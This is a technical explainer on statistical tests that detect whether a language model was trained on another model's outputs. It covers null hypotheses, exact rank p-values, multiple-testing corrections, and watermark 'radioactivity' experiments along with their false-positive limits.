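# Detecting whether a model was trained on another model's outputs: statistical tests and their false-positive guarantees

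## What a test for imitation asks, and what a p-value can promise

Distillation, or imitation, means training one language model (the student) on text that another (the teacher) produced. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one. They can also do it with a rival's model, to acquire some of its abilities for much less than the rival spent developing them. Large AI companies have repeatedly reported that competitors distill their models, and some made public accusations in 2026.

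Suppose the owner of a teacher model suspects that another model was trained on the teacher's outputs, but that model's developer denies it and will not share the training data. Statistical tests for distillation try to settle the question by examining the suspected model, and most produce a p-value. A tiny p-value is evidence only against the specific hypothesis the tester set out to reject, which is often something other than "nobody copied", so it does not by itself prove copying.

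### How one model trains on another

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe the standard procedure. The developer starts with a base model $S_0$ and a list of prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, sends each prompt to the teacher $T$, and stores the answer $y_i = T(x_i)$. The developer then trains $S_0$ on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ by supervised fine-tuning. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so as to reduce

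$$-\sum_{t}\log p\,(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\;y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$$

across all the pairs. In words: given the prompt and what the teacher had written so far, the student comes to assign a higher probability to the token the teacher wrote next.

Training on a small amount of another model's output can improve a model substantially. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 worked answers to mathematics problems from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, discarded the malformed, repetitive and wrong ones, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,900 of the rest. This raised the smaller model's scores well above their starting point on two mathematics benchmarks.

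The trained student model is a file of weights. Each training pair changed many weights slightly, and later pairs changed the same weights again, so no single weight corresponds to a particular answer or its source. The developer can also delete the dataset and train the model further on other material. The teacher's owner has one record, the log of queries to the teacher, but collectors spread their queries over many accounts and resellers, as Chang and colleagues note. Even a perfect log would only show that somebody collected answers, not what they did with them.

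### Four histories that make two models alike

The remaining evidence is that the suspect model resembles the teacher. It produces text like the teacher's, or gives the teacher's text unusually high probability. Direct training on the teacher's outputs, which the owner alleges, would explain this, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

One is second-hand exposure, where the teacher's text reaches the suspect through other people. Users post chatbot answers on websites, and developers crawl websites for training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure covers all models, so any single teacher's share is smaller, but training on a recent crawl almost certainly means training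 on some output from rival models.

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model, R1, on outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. In an appendix to that paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that the underlying base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders cannot verify this account. But any developer who crawls the web could collect another model's outputs in this way, so a test has to account for the possibility whether or not it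 happened with R1.

A model can also be exposed to a teacher's outputs second-hand, through an intermediate model. If one company trains a model on a teacher's outputs with permission, and a second company trains on that model's outputs, the second company's model may resemble a teacher that the company never queried. Rawat and colleagues warn that the candidate teachers in any real investigation may have been trained on each other's outputs.

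Shared training data is another innocent explanation, and its effect can be strong. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared models from Pythia, a family of open research models. Two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. On an existing measure of how often two models' outputs match, these independent models had a similarity of 0.798. A real derivative, made by training the first Pythia model further, scored lower, at 0.771.

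Commercial chatbots show something similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and found that the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran controlled fine-tuning experiments and found that the fine-tuning data could reveal or amplify this kind of convergence but could not introduce it. They conclude that models probably acquire it in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. If so, broad similarity in ideas and phrasing is poor evidence of whose answers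 a model was fine-tuned on. There could still be finer signals, which later tests look for.

The remaining possibility is that both models derive from the same weights. Many developers publish their models' weights, and others build on them. Two companies that start from the same published base model will end up with similar products even if neither saw the other's output. The suspect model may also be built on the owner's published model, which could breach a licence but is different from training on the owner's outputs.

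A suspect model can have several of these histories at once. It can share a base model with the teacher, and its training data can include web pages the teacher was also trained on and a few thousand of the teacher's answers from a forum.

### What the null hypothesis has to cover

The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is the statement that a test can reject. For a rejection to support an accusation of copying, $H_0$ must include every way the suspect model could have been trained without copying. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) build this into their definitions in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, where the case "the suspect was not trained on the teacher's outputs" must be a subset of $H_0$. $H_0$ may also include some models that were trained on the teacher's outputs, but if it excludes any innocent models, the test can correctly reject $H_0$ for them even though they did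 not copy.

This happened with the Pythia models. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a z-test to compare the similarity of the two independent models with the similarities of ten models from other makers. A z-test measures how many standard deviations a value lies above the average of a set of reference values. The result, p = 0.0000096, is a sound reason to reject the hypothesis that the two models are no more alike than models from unrelated developers, but it is worthless as evidence that one model came from the other, since neither did.

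The right null hypothesis is hard to specify. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, study the related question of whether a model's training data contained a given text. They ask whether "not trained on this text" should cover training sets that contain a near copy of the text or quotations from it. They imagine a developer who removes every line of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published books than to a version with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because the web contains many reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan stories about Harry Potter. A test that compares the two versions would therefore give a false positive, even though the developer had deliberately excluded the books.

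Second-hand exposure creates the same difficulty for distillation. Some owners watermark the teacher's text with a hidden statistical pattern that depends on a secret key, then test whether the suspect's text is independent of that key. Shared data or shared weights can create a dependence only if the teacher's marked text had already got into them. If a stranger posts the teacher's answers on a website and the suspect's developer crawls it, the dependence is real and rejecting independence is correct. The owner has then shown that the teacher's text reached the suspect, but not that the developer queried the teacher in breach of its terms.

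### False alarms, misses and p-values

A test boils the suspect down to a single number, a score, and rejects $H_0$ if the score falls in some chosen region. Two probabilities describe how well this works:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\Pr(\text{reject}\mid H_0\text{ true}),\qquad \text{power}=\Pr(\text{reject}\mid \text{suspect is a student}).$$

When $H_0$ covers all the innocent histories, the false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that the test flags. Power, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real students that it flags. Low power doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it makes a negative result nearly meaningless, because a test that flags only one student in fifty passes the other 49.

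If $H_0$ is true, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the p-values are valid, a tester who rejects $H_0$ whenever $p\le 0.01$ has a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

The probability that a suspect is innocent depends partly on how many suspects are guilty to begin with, and a p-value contains no information about that. Reading p = 0.01 as a 1% chance of innocence is therefore wrong, and the error can be large. Suppose one of 100 suspects is a real student, and the test has a 1% false-positive rate and 50% power. On average, it flags 0.5 students and about one innocent model (99 × 0.01), so roughly two thirds of the models it flags are innocent. If ten of the 100 were students, that share would fall to about 15%.

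### Exact p-values from ranks

To compute a p-value the tester needs to know how the score behaves when $H_0$ is true. For some watermarks one can work this out from the way the key selects tokens. A more general method needs no theory of the score at all. It needs controls: other objects that can go through the same scoring procedure as the one in question. If $s_0$ is the score of interest and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the scores of $M$ controls, then

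$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j : s_j\ge s_0\}}{M+1}.$$

With 999 controls, a score that beats them all gives p = 1/1000 = 0.001. If four controls match or beat the score, p = 5/1000 = 0.005. The 1 in the numerator counts the object itself. Without it, a top score would give p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. With M controls, p cannot be lower than $1/(M+1)$, so an owner who wants to report p = 0.001 needs at least 999 controls.

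The p-value is exact if the $M+1$ scores are exchangeable under $H_0$, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The score of interest is then equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ ranks, so its chance of ranking in the top $r$ is $r/(M+1)$, which is the p-value for rank $r$. (Ties count against rejection, so they reduce the test's power but don't affect its validity.) This argument holds whatever the score measures, so a badly designed score will miss students but won't raise the false-positive rate.

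Everything therefore rests on exchangeability, and there are two rather different ways of getting it.

The tester can create the randomness that the p-value relies on. Chang and colleagues rank the owner's real watermark key among 999 others from the same random generator. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who test for shared weights, compare the true order of a model's training examples with random reshufflings of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a news publisher who attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model has had no contact with the number, the chance that it ranks the true one first among the billion possibilities is at most one in a billion. In each case, the suspect's architecture and training data cannot have influenced the random choice, so the false-positive guarantee holds for any innocent suspect, including one that closely resembles the teacher.

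Alternatively, the tester can assume that an innocent suspect is like a random draw from the population that supplied the controls. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same formula for a new observation ranked against a reference set of clean ones. In a distillation test, the controls are models known not to have trained on the teacher's outputs, and the suspect is ranked among them. The mathematics is just as exact if the assumption holds, but nobody draws frontier models at random. If the controls are small, old research models and the suspect is a large recent one, it might outscore all 999 controls merely because large recent models resemble each other.

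Even when the randomness is real, the false-positive guarantee holds only on average. Bates and colleagues note that the rank p-value is valid on average over reference sets, so a user who keeps one unlucky set can get too many false alarms indefinitely. For Chang and colleagues, the average is over keys. For any one clean model, 5% of the keys must rank in the top 5%, but the same few keys can rank there for model after model. They checked 1,000 keys on 43 clean models, each at three settings of randomness. At a nominal 5% false-positive rate, the median key gave false alarms in 4.3% of cases and the worst in 23% to 26%, depending on the version of the watermark. Some of that spread is luck, but with perfect exchangeability the worst key would rarely exceed 13.5%. An owner has one real key and can find out whether it is a bad one only by measuring its false-alarm rate.

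### Proved and measured error rates

A test's false-positive rate can be proved from an explicit assumption, such as "the owner drew the key at random", or measured by running the test on innocent models and counting how many it flags. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) takes the second approach. Nobody knows how its score is distributed for independent or distilled models, so the method trains some models of each kind and estimates both distributions from them. Zhang and colleagues think such measurements cannot give convincing evidence against a production model. The tester does not know the real training set and could not afford to retrain the model without the disputed data, so there is never an innocent version of the suspect model to test. This objection is strong against a claimed false-positive rate of one in a million. It seems less damaging to a modest claim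 with well-matched controls, though how well they match is still a matter of judgement.

Measurement also has a plain limit of sample size. Say a test raises no false alarm on $n$ innocent models. If its true false-positive rate is $f$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $f$ gives the upper 95% bound,

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

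For n = 10 the bound is 25.9%, so a test that cleared all ten innocent models could still, given only these results, accuse about one innocent developer in four. For n = 100 the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 innocent models with no false alarms, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

Independent trials are also hard to get. Of the 43 clean models that Chang and colleagues used, 17 belong to the Qwen family. Running each model at three settings gives 129 cases, but they are not all independent. The bound also fails if the tester used the same clean models to choose the threshold.

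### Many suspects, many teachers

An owner usually tests more than one model. Suppose the owner tests 50 models independently at the 1% level, and none of them was trained on the outputs of the owner's model. The probability that all 50 pass is $0.99^{50}$, so the chance of at least one false accusation is about 39%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, $m$, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by $m$. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the chance of any false accusation is at most the original threshold. With 50 suspects and an overall threshold of 1%, each test needs a p-value of 0.0002 or less, so a rank test needs at least 4,999 controls.

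The count $m$ has to include everything the tester tried. Rawat and colleagues pick the best-scoring of $K$ candidate teachers and multiply its p-value by $K-1$. An owner who audits 50 models and publishes only the one striking result has also selected from many results, but readers cannot correct for this unless they learn about the other 49.

Bonferroni does not require the tests to be independent. This matters when several p-values come from a single set of controls, because an unlucky set distorts all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test, produces too many false positives in this setting. With large samples and three tests for every reference observation, its false-positive rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

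### What the tester can see

Tests also differ in the access they need. A tester who has the suspect model's weights can examine it in any way, including comparing its weights directly with another model's. A tester who has token probabilities can feed in any text, such as the teacher's answers, and read the probability the suspect assigns to each token. A tester with text-only access can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. Strictly, "black-box" means text-only access, but some authors use the term loosely. Rawat and colleagues, for example, call their method black-box although it uses token probabilities.

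A tester who can't see a model's probabilities can partly make up for this by sampling from the model repeatedly. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave a model the first 16 tokens of a passage, sampled the next token several times, and counted how often the true continuation appeared. Their test needs only the ranking of passages by probability. The estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one after a single sample per passage, and 0.92 after sixteen. But they did this for three million passages, which takes a very large number of queries.

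It also matters whether the owner knows the text that the suspect may have trained on. Sander and colleagues call the setting supervised if the owner has kept all the answers that the teacher gave to the suspect's developer and can probe the suspect with that text. In the unsupervised setting, the developer used no identifiable account, so the owner has to use fresh text from the same teacher on similar subjects. Sander and colleagues consider this setting the most realistic.

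## Finding traces of watermarked text in a student: the radioactivity test

An owner is much better able to detect that a student was trained on the teacher's text if that text carried a hidden watermark before anyone collected it. The student picks up a faint version of the watermark, which the owner can look for using the key. The idea comes from work on images. In 2020 Alexandre Sablayrolles and three colleagues altered pictures so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace, a property they called radioactivity. In 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that the same thing happens with language models. Existing watermarks, which developers had built to recognise AI-written text, also leave a trace in students, so Sander and colleagues did not need to design a new one.

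### The green-list watermark

The main experiments use a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and others published in 2023. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. The watermark intervenes just before that conversion:

1. The software takes the last $k$ tokens, called the window, and combines them with the owner's secret key $s$ in a hash function, which turns them into one scrambled number. Sander and colleagues start from $h=0$ and update $h\leftarrow(h\cdot s+x)\bmod(2^{64}-1)$ for each token $x$ in the window.
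2. That number seeds a random number generator, which picks a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. These tokens are the green list for this window.
3. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model samples the next token as usual.

The same window always gives the same green list, so the owner can reconstruct every list later. To anyone without the key, the lists look random. If the green tokens together had probability $G$ before the boost, afterwards they have

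$$G'=\frac{G\,e^{\delta}}{G\,e^{\delta}+1-G}.$$

Sander and colleagues used $\gamma=0.25$, $\delta=3$ and a window of two tokens. When the green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, the boost raises their share to 87%. But when the model assigns 99.9% probability to a token that is not green, the boost raises the green share only from 0.1% to 2%. The watermark therefore accumulates mostly where several words would do equally well, and hardly at all where the next token is nearly certain, as in much computer code.

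To check whether a passage came from the teacher, the owner counts the green tokens in it. With these settings, about 100 tokens are usually enough for a p-value near one in a million.

Sander and colleagues also tried a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. It uses the key and window to assign every token $v$ a random number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model emits the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's ordinary probability. Averaged over keys, this leaves every token's probability unchanged. The scheme was about as radioactive as the green list.

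### Looking for the mark in a model

Counting the green tokens in text generated by the suspect model works poorly as a test, because the green lists of different windows are unrelated. Learning that "nice" is a favoured word after "weather is" doesn't help a student predict which words the key favours after "stock market". The student can show the watermark only after windows that occurred in the marked text it trained on. Llama, the model family used in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion possible two-token windows, while the training set had about 14 million tokens. Many windows in the student's ordinary output therefore never appeared in the marked text. After those windows, its tokens are green at the base rate of $\gamma$, which dilutes the signal from the windows that did appear.

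If the owner can see the suspect's token probabilities, "reading mode" avoids most of this dilution. The owner feeds watermarked text from the teacher into the suspect and, at each position, checks whether the suspect's most probable next token is on the green list for the preceding window. If the watermarked text is "the weather is nice" and the suspect predicts "sunny" after "the weather is", the owner scores "sunny" and ignores "nice". The teacher chose a word under the watermark in each of these contexts, so the owner tests the suspect where it is most likely to have picked up traces of the watermark.

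If the owner can see only the suspect model's text output, the test has to use text that the suspect generates. Sander and colleagues prompted the suspect with the teacher's questions and scored a token in the answer only if the window of tokens before it belonged to a chosen set. If the owner has kept the answers that the suspect's developer collected, the set contains all the windows in those answers. Otherwise, the owner generates new watermarked text on similar subjects and uses the windows in that text.

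In a trial where 1% of the student's training data was marked and the owner had kept all of it, this filter lowered p from about $10^{-8}$ to about $10^{-12}$ after 75,000 scored tokens. In another trial, with unmarked prompts and 10% marked training data, filtering on the known windows barely changed the average result, from $10^{-4.7}$ to $10^{-5.5}$. It helped the worst of ten runs more, lowering p from $10^{-1.9}$, not far below the usual 5% threshold, to $10^{-3.7}$.

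### From a green count to a p-value

Let $N$ be the number of tokens scored and $S$ the number of them that are green. The null hypothesis is that $S$ has a binomial distribution with parameters $N$ and $\gamma$, the distribution of the number of heads in $N$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\gamma$. If the owner observes $s_{\text{obs}}$ green tokens, then

$$p=\Pr(S\ge s_{\text{obs}})=\sum_{j=s_{\text{obs}}}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\gamma^{j}(1-\gamma)^{N-j}.$$

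The argument for this null uses only the randomness of the key. If the suspect has had no contact with the marked text, its choice of token after a given window cannot depend on that window's green list. The hash puts each token on the list with probability $\gamma$, independently for each window. Two models with the same training data, like the Pythia pair for which the similarity test gave the wrong result, would therefore both score about $\gamma$, as long as none of the shared data was watermarked.

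In the reading-mode experiments, $N$ was 225,000. With $\gamma=0.25$ the expected green count is 56,250, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}=\sqrt{225{,}000\times0.25\times0.75}\approx205.$$

A p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to about 4.3 standard deviations, or roughly 880 extra green tokens, which raises the green share from 25% to about 25.4%. Nobody could notice this shift by reading the output, but it is very unlikely to occur by chance over 225,000 independent trials. An excess of about one percentage point would lower the p-value to $10^{-30}$.

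The smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of $N$. With 10,000 tokens, the same p-value of 0.00001 would require an excess of nearly two percentage points, so testing a model takes far more text than testing a passage.

A rejection shows that text watermarked with this key entered the suspect model's training data, possibly through a web crawl. The test also cannot detect training on answers the teacher gave before its owner switched the watermark on.

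### Why repeated text breaks the test

The binomial formula treats the $N$ scored tokens as independent draws, but language is repetitive. Suppose every combination of window and token appears four times in the scored text. There are only $N/4$ independent draws, each counted four times. The expected count stays the same, but its standard deviation doubles. An excess of 880 is now 2.1 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so the true p-value is about 0.017, while the formula still gives 0.00001. Scoring each combination only once fixes this, as ordinary watermark detectors already did.

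This isn't enough when testing a model, because the owner gives the suspect marked text as input, and models often repeat their input. Sander and colleagues give the example "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." If "nice" is green after "weather is", even a model never trained on watermarked text will probably predict "nice" after the second "The weather is", by copying the first sentence. The same thing happens with text-only access if a marked question asks the suspect to repeat a sentence.

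So the owner must also skip any position whose window has already appeared in the suspect's input, which is the earlier part of the passage in reading mode and the prompt with text-only access. The marked text in that input then reflects only the green lists of other windows, so it contains no information about the list the owner is about to check.

Sander and colleagues tested the effect of omitting this exclusion on a student that had trained on no marked text, for which valid p-values should average 0.5. With text-only access, the p-values averaged less than $10^{-30}$ when the tester scored each combination once but did not exclude windows from the prompt. This would have given an owner overwhelming but false evidence that the student had trained on marked text. With the exclusion, the average was 0.42. In reading mode, the averages were 0.053 without the exclusion and 0.46 with it.

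The corrected averages are still slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suspect that overlaps between sequences shorter than the full window leave some dependence. They ran a few dozen checks on a clean student, using different texts and settings. These runs are enough to show that the p-values are not wildly wrong, but too few to confirm that values below 0.00001 occur only once in 100,000 tests. That rate comes from the proof, which relies on independence assumptions.

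Those assumptions can also fail when the test is applied to documents that a language model has rephrased. A publisher could protect its articles by having a watermarked model reword them before publication. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out that the binomial null holds only if the watermark acts token by token. Suppose the rephrasing software instead writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the highest share of green tokens. This selects text whose most natural continuations happened to be green. A suspect model that writes like the rephrasing model will predict those continuations and score above $\gamma$, even if it never trained on the watermarked text. De-duplication doesn't help, because the dependence comes from the owner's selection.

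### The 2024 experiments

In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama-2-chat and the student was Llama-1, each with 7 billion parameters. Sander and colleagues chose a student whose original training data differed from the teacher's, so that a shared base model would not bias the results. They showed the teacher an instruction with three examples and had it write 20 more instruction-answer pairs at a time, both with and without the watermark. After removing unfinished answers and near-duplicates, they had 100,000 pairs, about 14 million tokens. They fine-tuned the student on six mixtures of the same size, in which the watermarked share was 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100%.

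The watermark did not make the data noticeably worse for training. The students' average score on four benchmarks stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 at every reported share of watermarked data. Chang and colleagues later found that students trained on a watermarked teacher's reasoning traces did as well at mathematics as a student of an unwatermarked teacher. A rival that distills a watermarked model therefore loses little performance, and probably won't notice the watermark from how the student performs.

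How much marked data the test needed depended on what the owner could see and what the owner had kept:

| Access to the suspect | Owner kept the collected answers | Owner has only fresh text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | $p<10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | $p<10^{-5}$ with 5% marked |
| Text only | $p<10^{-10}$ with 1% marked | $p<10^{-5}$ with about 10% marked |

The text-only results came from about 1.5 million generated tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering and de-duplication. Sander and colleagues estimate that generating this much text takes around 10,000 queries, which a company could afford but the suspect model's developer could notice if it monitors usage.

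An owner may have a large log of the teacher's outputs, only a small part of which the suspect's developer used. With 5% of the training data marked and access to token probabilities, the average p-value was $10^{-5.8}$ when only 0.1% of the owner's probing text had been in the training set. It was $10^{-6.5}$ at 1%, $10^{-16}$ at 5%, and below $10^{-30}$ at 10%. Sander and colleagues also tried a test that needs no watermark, which checks whether the suspect assigns higher probability to the logged answers than to new text from the same teacher. It worked very well when the student had trained on most of the log, but stopped working when that share fell below about 2%. The watermark test still works at such low shares because two-token windows from the training set often reappear in new text by the same teacher.

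Several other experiments varied the training, with all of the data marked and only 10,000 predictions scored in reading mode. The standard setting gave a p-value of $10^{-32}$, which corresponds to a green share of about 30% instead of 25%. Even a student trained entirely on marked answers therefore reproduces only a small part of the teacher's bias. The trace grew stronger with a tenfold higher learning rate, which gave $10^{-58}$, and with more passes through the data, where four passes gave $10^{-35}$ and one gave $10^{-21}$. Fine-tuning with Q-LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, weakened the trace to $10^{-11}$. The size of the teacher hardly mattered.

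The test gave much weaker evidence when the watermark used longer windows. In a text-only trial that scored 30,000 tokens from continuations of Wikipedia articles, the green-list watermark gave p-values of $10^{-44}$ for windows of one token, $10^{-10}$ for two and $10^{-1.4}$ for four. Longer windows repeat less often in training, so the student has less chance to memorise what follows each one, and it has seen fewer of the windows that appear in the test.

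The test text also has to match the training text in subject matter. After the student was trained on marked English text, the owner's test gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but only between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ in other languages. An owner who doesn't know what the rival collected can test many kinds of text and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, though this assumes the results are independent.

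A developer might try to remove the trace by training the student further. Sander and colleagues took a student whose training data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. The average $\log_{10}p$ went from −15 to −8, so about half of the evidence on that scale disappeared, but what remained was still strong. They tried only one such round, so their experiment doesn't show whether more training, or reinforcement learning, would remove the rest.

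All these figures are averages of $\log_{10}p$, usually over ten batches of text. Sander and colleagues caution that such an average is not strictly a p-value. They also could not train many students for each setting, so the reported spread shows how much the result varies with the probing text, not from one student to another. Variation between students doesn't affect the false-positive guarantee, but it does affect a claim such as "5% is enough", which they say holds only for their watermark and training method.

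### Partial inheritance and the two error rates

The binomial proof covers only false positives. Predicting how often the test will miss a trained student requires a model of how much of the watermark a student absorbs. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (Cai, Li and Zhang, 2025) provides one. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect's tokens are independent of the pseudo-random numbers that the key generates. Under the alternative, a perfect copy would have the same next-token probabilities as the watermarked teacher, including their dependence on the key. Real students copy imperfectly, so the paper defines partial inheritance by a bound on the distance between the suspect's distribution and the watermarked one.

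Such a bound is easiest to understand when the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. If the marked teacher picks green tokens with probability $g$ and the suspect is within distance $d$ of it, the suspect must pick them with probability at least $g-d$. If $g=0.6$ and $d=0.3$, the suspect picks green tokens at least 30% of the time, compared with 25% for an innocent model. If $d$ were 0.4, the minimum would be 20%, too low to guarantee that the suspect picks green tokens more often than an innocent model.

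The test sums a pivotal statistic over the tokens. A statistic is pivotal if its distribution under the null is known whatever the suspect writes. For the green list, the statistic is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. For the Aaronson–Kirchner scheme, it can be $-\ln(1-R)$, where $R$ is the random number attached to the chosen token, and under the null the sum over $N$ tokens follows a gamma distribution. The tester rejects the null if the sum exceeds a threshold. Cai, Li and Zhang derive the optimal threshold and prove that the test controls both the false-positive rate and the miss rate, under independence assumptions on the scored tokens.

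A rougher calculation for the green list shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose an innocent model is green with probability $\gamma$ and a student with probability at least $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and the tester rejects if the green share exceeds the midpoint, $\gamma+\varepsilon/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent variables strays from its mean, then gives

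$$\Pr(\text{false positive})\le e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2},\qquad \Pr(\text{miss})\le e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

To keep the false-positive and false-negative rates both below 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 tokens if the student's share of green-list tokens is five percentage points above chance, and about 576,000 if it is 0.4 points above.

The owner controls the key, and so has some grounds for trusting the null distribution behind the false-positive guarantee. But the bound on misses depends on how much of the mark the suspect inherited, if any, and nobody outside the suspect's developer knows that. A negative result therefore supports only the conclusion that the suspect probably did not inherit more than a certain amount.

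Cai, Li and Zhang also prove an impossibility result for text without a watermark, which applies to most of the alternatives to this test. If the null hypothesis allows an innocent model to have any next-token probabilities, then for every student some possible innocent model behaves identically, and no test of behaviour can tell the two apart. A watermark solves this problem because an innocent model could match the key's random choices only by luck. Without a watermark, a test has to assume something about what innocent models are like. The researchers' trial was modest, with OPT, a family of open models from 2022, as the teacher and the older GPT-2 as the student.

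### Later uses, and problems found since 2024

The 2024 experiments are partly dated because their models, Llama-1 and Llama-2, are from 2023 and the students learned from short chat answers, whereas developers now mostly want a rival's long reasoning traces. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks all still transferred to a 3-billion-parameter student trained on worked reasoning for problems it could not already solve. The tester used reading mode on the training traces themselves, the setting in which the owner can most easily detect the watermark.

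Other papers apply the test in new settings. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses it on benchmark questions, so that a benchmark's maker can tell whether a developer trained on them. The questions are public, so the tester always has the right text for reading mode. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends the test to a student that never sees the teacher's text and trains only on the scores the teacher gives its answers. Hidden preferences in the scores carry over to the student's answers and remain detectable after further training, though a developer who targets them can weaken them. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) covers models that several parties train jointly. It replaces the theoretical null distribution with one estimated from models not trained on the marked data, so the test's validity again depends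 on whether those models resemble the suspect.

The most serious doubts concern the binomial p-value. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tried to reproduce the earlier results with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1,500 documents about fictional events. They found that the model, documents and key could interact in ways that invalidate the binomial assumptions even after careful de-duplication, especially in reading mode. They instead calculated p-values from the rank of the real key among a million random keys. For models that had seen no marked text, these p-values were close to uniform when pooled over many keys, as they should be. But one of the two keys used in their largest experiments gave consistently higher scores than the other on such models.

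They suggest that an owner may have to look for a "quiet" key, one that gives few false positives on representative clean models, before using it. That seems sensible, but the proof assumes a key drawn at random, so an owner who selects the key by testing it is relying partly on a measured error rate. They don't discuss this drawback.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured the same effect in ordinary text detection, where the tester examines a passage rather than a model. They tried 1,000 keys on 10,000 unmarked passages from each of several collections, using the exact binomial formula and scoring each combination of window and token once. At a nominal level of 1%, the green-list watermark's average false-positive rate was at most 0.9%, so the guarantee held. But on the worst collection, 14.7% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. Rates vary between keys because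 some word pairs are very common. A key that happens to make many of these pairs green will often flag innocent text, while one that makes few of them green will almost never do so. Innocent models also produce these common pairs, so the radioactivity test probably has the same weakness.

Their correction uses Markov's inequality. If the false-positive rate averages at most $t$ over all keys, then at most a share $\eta$ of the keys can have a rate above $t/\eta$. For a radioactivity test that rejects at 0.00001, at most about 0.3% of keys can have a false-positive rate above about 0.3%, which is still far higher than 0.00001. This is a worst-case bound, and most keys will have a much lower rate, but nothing stronger about a single fixed key follows from the average alone. The bound also requires the average to be right, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues question.

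In the same experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the signal faded quickly as marked text became a smaller share of the training data. The probability that a model trained on the marked documents scored higher than a clean one was 1.0 when marked text made up about 6% of the training tokens. It fell to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when marked text made up 0.05%. In longer runs of 10 billion tokens, the watermark test could not distinguish a model trained on one pass through the marked documents from a clean one. After 8 or 16 passes, the trace was clear in models trained from scratch, but not in an already pretrained model, which is where a distiller usually starts. Comparing how well the models predicted the documents worked almost perfectly throughout, but that method needs comparison data or reference models to give a p-value.

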